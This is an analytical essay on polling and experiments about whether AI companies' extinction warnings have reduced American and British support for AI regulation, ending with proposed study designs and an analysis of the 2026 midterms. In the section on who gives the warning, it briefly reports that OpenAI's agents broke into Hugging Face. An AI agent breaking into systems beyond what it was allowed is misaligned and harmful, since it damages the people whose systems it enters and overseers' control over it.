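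A British trial found a similar result for extinction warnings. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had asked for funding in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* because majorities tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few people do anything about it. In March 2026 the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports that on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all.

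A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that they were less willing to act than people who had read nothing. More than a quarter of all participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break this figure down by what they had read. That breakdown would be a much better measure of whether extinction warnings discourage action.

Messages about jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. This may be because the American test didn't include environmental harm, or because the two countries differ. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in focus groups that people who fear for their jobs often think retraining is their own responsibility, so they may worry a great deal without asking the government for anything.

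The founder also compares two real campaigns. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026 at the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is rather unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. A team of three at the campaign group ControlAI has also used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public.

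If campaigners do switch to jobs, children and data centres, they might win rules that do nothing about a catastrophe. For example, people who stop a data centre because of its water use may be content for the company to build it somewhere else. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which could later catch more dangerous behaviour, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits. The founder's example of a law that grew is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell and now covers far more than the content that harmed her, though most of what it covers is still harm from online services.

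### Who gives the warning

The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the closest thing to a test of company leaders as speakers, a set of focus groups from the summer of 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages persuade them. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

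In its July script, the firm argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in. Many were horrified, and a danger that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

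These results don't show that executives are poor messengers, because Engagious changed the message along with the speaker. It replaced an appeal to authority with an actual event and made other changes to the script. It also used new focus groups instead of assigning people to scripts at random. A prediction from an independent scientist might have done no better than Altman's, and an account of the break-in might have been very effective coming from Altman.

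People in the July groups supported six specific measures, such as a compulsory "kill switch" and a duty to report dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The executives' failure to convince conservatives of the danger therefore doesn't seem to have reduced support for those measures much. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

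No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people receive the same warning of catastrophe from a company head, an employee, a former employee or an independent scientist, though researchers have varied the source of messages about AI's effect on the environment. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked Americans to rate statements about AI by Altman, Pope Leo XIV and others, but removed the names so that people would react only to the words. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have measured how much each speaker's name raised or lowered the ratings.

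*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment with a more suitable range of writers. Some AI experts read a passage by Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Other experts read a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. But each man wrote a different text, so the experiment can't separate the writer's effect from the argument's, and experts' reactions are a poor guide to voters' reactions.

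There also appears to be no experiment that repeats AI warnings over weeks or months. Hou and colleagues say their single session can't rule out effects that build up over time.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test of whether the speaker matters would attribute the same warning to different speakers without lying to participants. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI is ideal because so many kinds of people signed it. Researchers could truthfully attribute it to the head of an AI company, a current or former employee, or a university scientist. They should describe the signatory without giving a name, because they couldn't separate the effect of Sam Altman's fame from the effect of his job.

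Participants would receive a short news item every week for eight weeks. They would be randomly assigned to see a warning in one, four or all eight of the items, and the rest would be about unrelated technology. A control group would get only unrelated items. Because everyone would read the same amount, fatigue with the survey wouldn't be mistaken for fatigue with the warnings.

Half of each group would also learn that an earlier warning had mostly not come true. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 are the best real example at present, and the other half could read an equally long history of GPT-2 that omits those fears. If Amodei's forecast about the internet does not come true by its deadline, it would be a better example.

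The researchers would need separate measures of belief in the danger, trust in the speaker, support for a particular law and the priority people give to AI. The priority question has to come first and should not mention AI, because any earlier mention would put AI in people's minds. Giving participants a chance to email a representative would show whether they care enough to act. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effects last.

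Different explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What the researchers should see |
|---|---|
| People discount a speaker who may profit | Company heads persuade less than scientists from the first warning |
| Message fatigue | Later warnings do less, whoever gives them and whether or not an earlier one failed |
| Cry-wolf effect | Warnings do less among people who have read about the failed one |
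| Helplessness | Belief in the danger rises while AI's priority falls |
| Backfire against regulation | Support for the law ends up lower than in the control group |

Any control group in 2026 will already have been exposed to some warnings about AI. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of additional warnings, and might miss any damage the earlier ones have already done.

It would also need a lot of people. To detect a fall in support from *p*₁ to *p*₂ between two groups, with the usual 5% chance of a false positive and 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number needed in each group is about:

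n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall in support from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 people per group. But the critics claim that repeated warnings do more damage when they come from people who sell AI. To test this, researchers must compare the effect of repetition for company heads with its effect for scientists. If repetition lowers support by five points for company heads and not at all for scientists, they would need about 2,700 people in each of four groups to detect the difference, or nearly 11,000 altogether. Hoes and Gilardi recruited roughly that many, but keeping people in a study for eight weeks would be harder than showing them five headlines.

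## Has support for regulation fallen as the warnings multiplied?

Support for regulating AI has not fallen in the polls that can show a trend. It held steady or rose in three American polls that repeated a question in the same words, and large majorities still wanted rules after the warnings of September 2026. Worry about extinction fell for a while after 2023 but then recovered. No poll can show how many people would want regulation if AI companies had never mentioned catastrophe.

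### Why the wording has to stay the same

In November 2022, a Harris poll with the research organisation MITRE estimated that 82% of American adults would support government regulation of AI. Two months later, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research charity that studies AI risk among other subjects, asked nearly the same question as Monmouth and estimated 70%. These swings probably reflect differences in the questions and samples much more than changes in opinion.

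Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that support for more AI regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026 (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Comparing the 66% with an earlier figure from a different pollster would repeat the same mistake and suggest a six-point fall. In a September 2024 YouGov survey, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules.

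Only a question that the same pollster repeats in the same words can show a trend, and long series of this kind are rare for AI, according to Our World in Data. The 70% from Rethink Priorities is still a useful baseline, because its 2,444 participants answered a month before company heads signed the extinction statement. Most Americans probably wanted AI regulation before they had heard many developers warn of catastrophe, so the warnings didn't create that support, though they could have strengthened or weakened it since.

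### Demand for rules

The table gives the three questions about regulation that pollsters asked more than once. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both come from universities.

| Pollster | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
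| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Navigator Research | They want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll reached 1,397 adults by phoning random numbers and has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 poll was about as precise, a five-point rise is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The share who thought the government was doing enough fell from 15% to 13%, and the share with no opinion fell from 16% to 13%. If people were becoming indifferent, we would expect the share with no opinion to rise.

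The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two waves, and 1,241 of them took part in both. Among them, the share who said "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. The rise could be due to chance, but a fall of even half a point is unlikely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos between the two waves, so there were ample warnings in that period. The share rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats, but these changes are less certain because each group had only a few hundred people.

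All three series begin in April 2025 or later, too late to show whether the warnings of 2023 reduced support for regulation within a year or two.

One related trend should worry people who want regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The survey covered 5,119 adults in February 2026 and was run by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation funded largely by a charitable trust. But Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans, which they weren't in 2024. The change of president explains that better than warnings do, since supporters of both parties heard the same warnings.

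### Fear of AI since 2023

Polls about fear go back further than polls about regulation. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup, with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compares the shares of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI. The polling firm Deltapoll questioned 2,055 people for the latest survey, which King's published with the research programme Responsible AI UK.

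Only one of the long series is about extinction. YouGov, a commercial pollster, asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" (YouGov 2023). It repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November (YouGov 2023) and with 1,110 at the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). The figures below count people who were very or somewhat concerned.

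| Pollster | What people said | First reading | Readings in between | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
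| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| King's College London | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | | 52% (June 2026) |

The ten-point fall in YouGov's series between April 2023 and December 2024 is the best evidence for the critics in these polls. It is too large to be chance, and it happened as warnings of extinction became routine without any disaster, roughly as Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. Concern about harm in Gallup's polls fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025.

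People did not become indifferent to regulation when their worry about extinction fell. In YouGov's September 2024 survey, about three months before that worry reached its lowest reading, 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Worry rose again in the first half of 2025, while the warnings continued. If repeated warnings had been making people less worried, worry should have kept falling. It may have dipped simply because chatbots seemed uncanny in early 2023 and ordinary a year later.

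People who say they know a lot about AI are more worried about it than others, though they have presumably heard more of the warnings. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of everyone. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Worried people may read more about AI, so these results don't show that the warnings raise concern, but they do make it difficult to argue that familiarity with the warnings usually lowers it.

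YouGov's question is also rather vague. Rethink Priorities notes that people could take "concerned" to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be very bad, or that they feel anxious about it. When it asked in April 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. So perhaps half of the people who told YouGov they were concerned did not think extinction was likely in their lifetime.

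### Who became more worried

The steady average in the Pew series hides large changes within age groups. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the series by age, using a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

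The older group is the only one in which many people have become less concerned about AI since 2023. Most of those who changed their minds are apparently now about equally concerned and excited, and the share who are more excited than concerned is still only 8%. Message fatigue could explain this, but the question is about AI in daily life, and people in their fifties may just have got used to having it at work.

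Concern about AI ending humanity has also split along political lines. Between 2023 and September 2026, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates became much less worried, overall concern must now be higher than in 2023.

Conservatives' concern has not grown despite three more years of warnings. This may be because they don't believe technology executives, or because President Trump opposes slowing AI down. But the share of liberals who are concerned has risen 19 percentage points since 2023, which would be surprising if the warnings no longer had any effect.

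### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans soon after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. In the Politico poll that Landymore describes, about two-thirds of adults, including 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters, saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. While 17% of adults were almost certain that it could, 22% thought the risk was very small or zero. Nearly half (48%) agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in its development.

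CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI down but not stop it.

Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Guardrails for AI were important for the United States to establish according to 91%, including 74% who said it was very important. Independent safety standards had the support of 86%, even at the cost of slower development, while 9% opposed them. When given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

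The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important.

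Other polls had similar results. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports majority support for more regulation, and distrust of big technology companies among supporters of both parties. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was also published after the September warnings.

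These results show what people thought after the warnings, but few show whether opinion changed. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 80% concerned about AI in general. In September, it found 73% concerned about AI and human survival, which was a different question, so the lower figure doesn't establish a decline. The poll asked about harm in daily life both times, and the result hardly moved (55% and 53%).

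Polls on the pace of AI are also hard to compare. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% in late September. But 16% of February respondents chose "not sure", while everyone in the September poll seems to have picked a speed. Leaving out the unsure raises the February figure to 63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2), or 75%. Depending on the method, the September warnings coincided with either almost no change or an eleven-point fall in the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly, and neither conclusion is safe. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of voters, published on 16 September, in which only half said that AI was moving too fast.

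Of the series on regulation, only Navigator's has readings from both before and after the September warnings. Its figure rose, but it has no readings between December and October, so we can't tell how much of the increase came before September.

### How questions raise the numbers

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them, which is called acquiescence bias. Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser reviewed experiments in which some people judged a statement and others judged its opposite. On average, 52% agreed with the statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. If the statement had been about AI rules, the pollster's choice of version could have changed measured support by about ten points.

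The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much question format may matter. The institute favours stricter AI policy and paid for the survey, which reached 1,007 likely voters through online panels in June 2026. The same people answered questions in three formats.

| Format | Least popular item | Most popular item |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it (82%) | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (86%) |
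| Choose between two policies | Safety standards led by government, not companies (62%) | Mandatory standards, not "no regulation" (78%) |
| Support or oppose one proposal | National-security testing by the federal government (59%) | Compulsory safety testing before release (71%) |

Agreement bias can't explain the whole gap, because the items also differ in content. An off switch is easier to like than a government testing programme. But even the least popular proposal in the table had more than twice as much support as opposition (59% to 23%).

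Poll answers also depend on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose it when the alternative was allowing data centres with safety rules.

Mentioning the other side of an argument can lower support too. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of respondents favoured a pause on some AI research. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders supported a pause and others opposed it, and estimated support at 51%. The more neutral wording may explain the difference, though one of the three versions of YouGov's question also mentioned opposition and still got 60% support.

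Surveys test support for rules better when they mention a drawback. The Public Citizen memo describes a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in AI and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for slowing down.

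But 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so many people would see "even if it slows down AI development" as a benefit. This makes the 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll weaker evidence of support for regulation than it seems. A harder question would be whether people would accept regulation if it meant higher prices, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead. The AI Policy Institute came closer when it asked voters whether policy should focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities. They chose safety review by 69% to 19%.

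Sponsors can choose wording that favours their position. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, well above the 48% in Politico's poll a year later. Much of the difference may come from the words "until safety is proven", since few people want to say they would go ahead with something unsafe. On regulation in general, though, the advocacy groups' figures are not unusually high. Support for single proposals in the AI Policy Institute's survey is mostly below the 74% support for an agency in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll.

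Question wording that favors regulation inflates measured support much more than it distorts the trend. If the wording adds ten points every year, the change from one year to the next stays the same. The wording is therefore a good reason to doubt that 91% of Americans have a firm view about guardrails, but a much weaker reason to doubt that support has held up.

### What else could have moved opinion

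Support could have risen overall even if the warnings were lowering it. Suppose that between December 2025 and October 2026 the warnings lowered support for regulation by five points and other events raised it by eleven. Navigator's figure would have risen by six points, as it did, and the critics would be right that the warnings had done harm.

Fear of job losses is probably the most important other influence. The share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Gallup found a smaller rise over the past year, from 73% to 79%. The breakdown by age in the Pew surveys that McClain and Park report is more revealing. This table gives the change in percentage points between 2024 and 2026.

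| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern about AI grew. Four groups are too few to prove a link, and other differences between generations could produce the same order. But warnings of extinction apply to all ages equally, so they can't easily explain why young people became more worried while people in their fifties became less worried.

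Developers' warnings may also have contributed to fears about jobs. Many young people have probably heard the forecast about entry-level office jobs from Amodei, who runs an AI company. If it frightened them, this kind of developer warning increased concern about AI, regardless of the effect of warnings about extinction.

Public anger has grown much faster over data centres than over AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, far more than chance could explain. The reasons are mostly practical. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Demand for AI regulation barely rose in the Annenberg surveys over the same four months, so this anger doesn't seem to turn quickly into support for AI rules.

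More people also use AI now. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question changed slightly. Wider use probably reduces demand for regulation a little, since 63% of heavy users in the summer Annenberg survey said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Even so, Navigator Research found that 57% of people who say they love AI want more regulation of it.

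The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 may have raised support as well. None of the three regulation series has readings from the last week of June and the first week of August, which would have made it possible to estimate by how much.

The warnings can't have reduced support for independent safety standards by more than 14 points among the people in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, because 86% of them supported the standards. Another 9% opposed them, and only 5% took no side. If we deduct ten points from support for the question's generous wording, the limit rises to 24 points. On Navigator's plainer question, the limit is 34 points, including the 12% who want less regulation.

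Support could therefore have fallen by ten or fifteen points, a substantial loss. But if most people had become indifferent, they would not give these answers, unless a great many say they support regulation without caring much whether it happens.

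## Why do so few worried people treat AI as a priority?

The most likely reason is that the danger hasn't yet changed anything in most people's lives, while high prices and a war have. Years of warnings may also have made people indifferent, but the polls offer little evidence of that. AI already ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns months before the burst of warnings in September 2026.

The best evidence for indifference comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

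People worried about AI may care about it without choosing it as a priority. Each person could choose only two priorities, and someone who can't pay the rent may choose rent and health care.

But the figures also weaken the critics' case. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two priorities, about 2% think so and do rank it there. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Both percentages are rough because of rounding, and the gap between them is too small to mean much. People who believe in the danger give AI hardly any more priority than people who don't, so disbelief can't be the main reason AI ranks low.

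Some people who said AI was likely to cause human extinction may have meant in a distant century, in which case they would have good reason to put immediate concerns such as rent first. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, far fewer people thought extinction was likely within ten years than within fifty.

### Where AI ranks

A second poll that month had almost the same result. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave 1,012 likely voters a list of 16 issues and asked which were the biggest and second biggest facing the country. One percent chose AI as the biggest, and 4% put it in their top two. The cost of living was in the top two for 46%, political corruption for 29%, and jobs and the economy for 23%.

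A low ranking in such a list doesn't prove that people are indifferent. Abortion, education and gun rights each got 2%, less than AI, yet Americans clearly care about abortion and guns. The ranking may also understate worry about AI, because a voter who fears losing her job to a chatbot could choose "jobs and the economy".

Polls taken after the September warnings seem to show much more interest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives October results from Gallup and from the Associated Press and NORC. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports what registered voters told the Associated Press and NORC they wanted from the next Congress.

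| Poll | What people chose or rated | AI | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | The two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | Cost of living 46%, health care 13% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | The most important issues in their vote | 35% | Cost of living 84%, health care 69% |
| AP-NORC, October | High priorities for the next Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living about 80%, ending the Iran war about 70% |
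| Gallup, 1–19 October | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | Situation in Iran 47% |

The jump from 4% to 35% is mostly due to a change in the question. Health care also jumped, from 13% to 69%, and concern about it is unlikely to have grown fivefold. In the AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October, the shares for five issues add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of them. No pollster appears to have repeated a top-two question after September, so AI's share on that measure may have doubled to 8% or not changed at all.

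The October polls show that a large minority now counts AI among the most important issues in their vote, but many worried people don't. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier, 64% had told the same pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Even if everyone who named AI as an important issue also thought it was developing too fast, about 29% of adults would hold that view without naming AI as an important issue.

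The economy remained voters' top issue. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities.

### The November election

On election day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the midterms as the first test of how voters feel about the AI race. Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands.

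Exit polls suggest that AI mattered in the 2026 elections mainly because of data centres, the buildings that house the computers it runs on. NBC's poll found that voters were most concerned with economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities opposed building a data centre in their community. It adds that in Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, people who opposed them voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger over data centres helped the Democrats in several important races.

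It may have helped, but the Ohio result is weak evidence. Brown also did well among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad, and many of them probably dislike data centres too. When most people in a state oppose something, the winner of an election will usually get most of their votes, whatever their reasons for choosing him.

The defeats of the AI industry's favoured candidates are also hard to interpret. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections, and most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which supports AI safeguards, called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans generally had a terrible night, and many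 of these candidates would probably have lost even without AI money.

The election shows that people will treat AI as a political issue when it means a data center near their homes, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction influenced many votes. A few days earlier, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But The Argument's poll shows that people can oppose something without choosing a senator because of it.

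### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations for AI's low ranking makes a prediction that data could in principle check.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The danger feels remote | AI ranks higher where people can see its effects |
| Prices, jobs and war crowd it out | AI rises when those problems ease, even without new warnings |
| Neither party owns the issue | Voters can't tell the parties apart on AI, and it rises once they take opposite sides |
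| People feel powerless | Worried people who think the government can't help rank AI lower than worried people who think it can |
| Repeated alarm has dulled people | AI falls as warnings accumulate, and people who have heard the most care least |

The explanation with the most support is that the danger seems remote. Jain argues that it stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI's impact in their own lives. Opposition to data centres fits that account well. In the Echelon Insights survey, 62% opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 44% who did so strongly. Fewer opposed a nuclear power plant (57%) or a data centre for online searches and video streaming (53%), so the link with AI seems to add something to the usual dislike of big, noisy buildings.

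The harm from AI seems remote, even though AI itself isn't. About half of American adults use chatbots, and only a quarter of Echelon Insights' respondents expected AI not to affect their lives. But many people apparently expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, though this was seven points more than a year earlier.

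Voters in The Argument's poll also opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain says already have the most exposure to AI. Most respondents work in neither, so they may be reacting to what they have seen or heard about rather than to what has happened to them.

If remoteness is the main cause, opinion could shift quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because voters who lost abortion rights could vote against the party responsible at the next election and change state laws, but after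 a serious loss of control over AI there might be much less left to fix.

Competition from other issues is certainly part of the explanation. In the Echelon Insights survey, the cost of living, corruption, democracy, and jobs and the economy took 60% of all the choices, leaving 40% for the other twelve issues. But crime and immigration faced the same competition, and each got more than twice AI's share. Competition can therefore explain why AI isn't near the top, but not why it is so close to the bottom. A better test would be possible if prices steadied or the war in Iran ended. If competition is holding AI down, it should then rise in the rankings even if nobody at an AI company says anything alarming.

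Polls disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, effectively a tie (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a "significant advantage". Pollsters often disagree, but a gap like this suggests many voters haven't made up their minds.

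*Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, supports that reading. Only 2% were unsure whether they approved of how Trump was doing his job, but 29% were unsure about his handling of AI policy, rising to 42% among Republicans. Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map" on what to do about AI, so voters who want strict rules can't be sure which party to choose.

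A party that adopted the issue might make it more prominent but also more partisan. Worry about AI ending humanity has already grown among liberals but not among conservatives. If regulation became a Democratic cause, more Democrats might base their vote on it, but Republicans who now favour it might change their minds.

Powerlessness is harder to check as an explanation, because no published poll seems to compare the priorities of worried people who trust the government to act with those of worried people who don't. It is plausible, since two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. But about four in ten voters want new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, which would be odd if they thought laws were useless. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most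 voters wanted new regulations and blamed the administration and Congress for not taking the risks seriously enough. This suggests that they think officials can affect those risks.

Anger over data centres is consistent with two explanations for why few worried people prioritise AI: its risks feel remote, or people feel powerless to prevent them. Data centres are visible, but residents can also ask a town council to refuse planning permission for one, which they can't do for superintelligence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing towns where residents can block a proposed data centre with towns where the state has taken over that decision. If people care equally in both, visibility matters more than power.

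The critics' argument depends on the idea that repeated alarm has dulled people's response, but this explanation has the least support. It requires that AI was once a higher priority. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, pollsters seldom listed AI among the issues facing voters, and most people had heard few or no warnings from AI companies. The share of people who treat AI as a priority started near zero and reached 4–6% by June 2026, so it can't have fallen much. The warnings may have failed to make AI a priority, but that doesn't mean they made people indifferent to it.

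Fatigue with warnings of doom may have kept AI from becoming a higher priority. AI became far more powerful and widely used between 2022 and 2026, so without that fatigue, the share of people who treat it as a priority might have risen to 15%. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so this is hard to rule out. But people tired of the warnings should also be less worried, and most Americans are still worried, especially those who say they know a lot about AI. Fatigue could still lead worried people to avoid the subject and give it lower priority. To find out, a pollster would need to ask the same people for their top two issues every few months and record how many warnings they had heard.

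### Why a low ranking matters for law

A law can fail even when most voters favour it. In April 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about 90% of Americans told pollsters that they favoured background checks on gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The usual explanation is that opponents were better organised and more likely to choose a senator on that issue alone.

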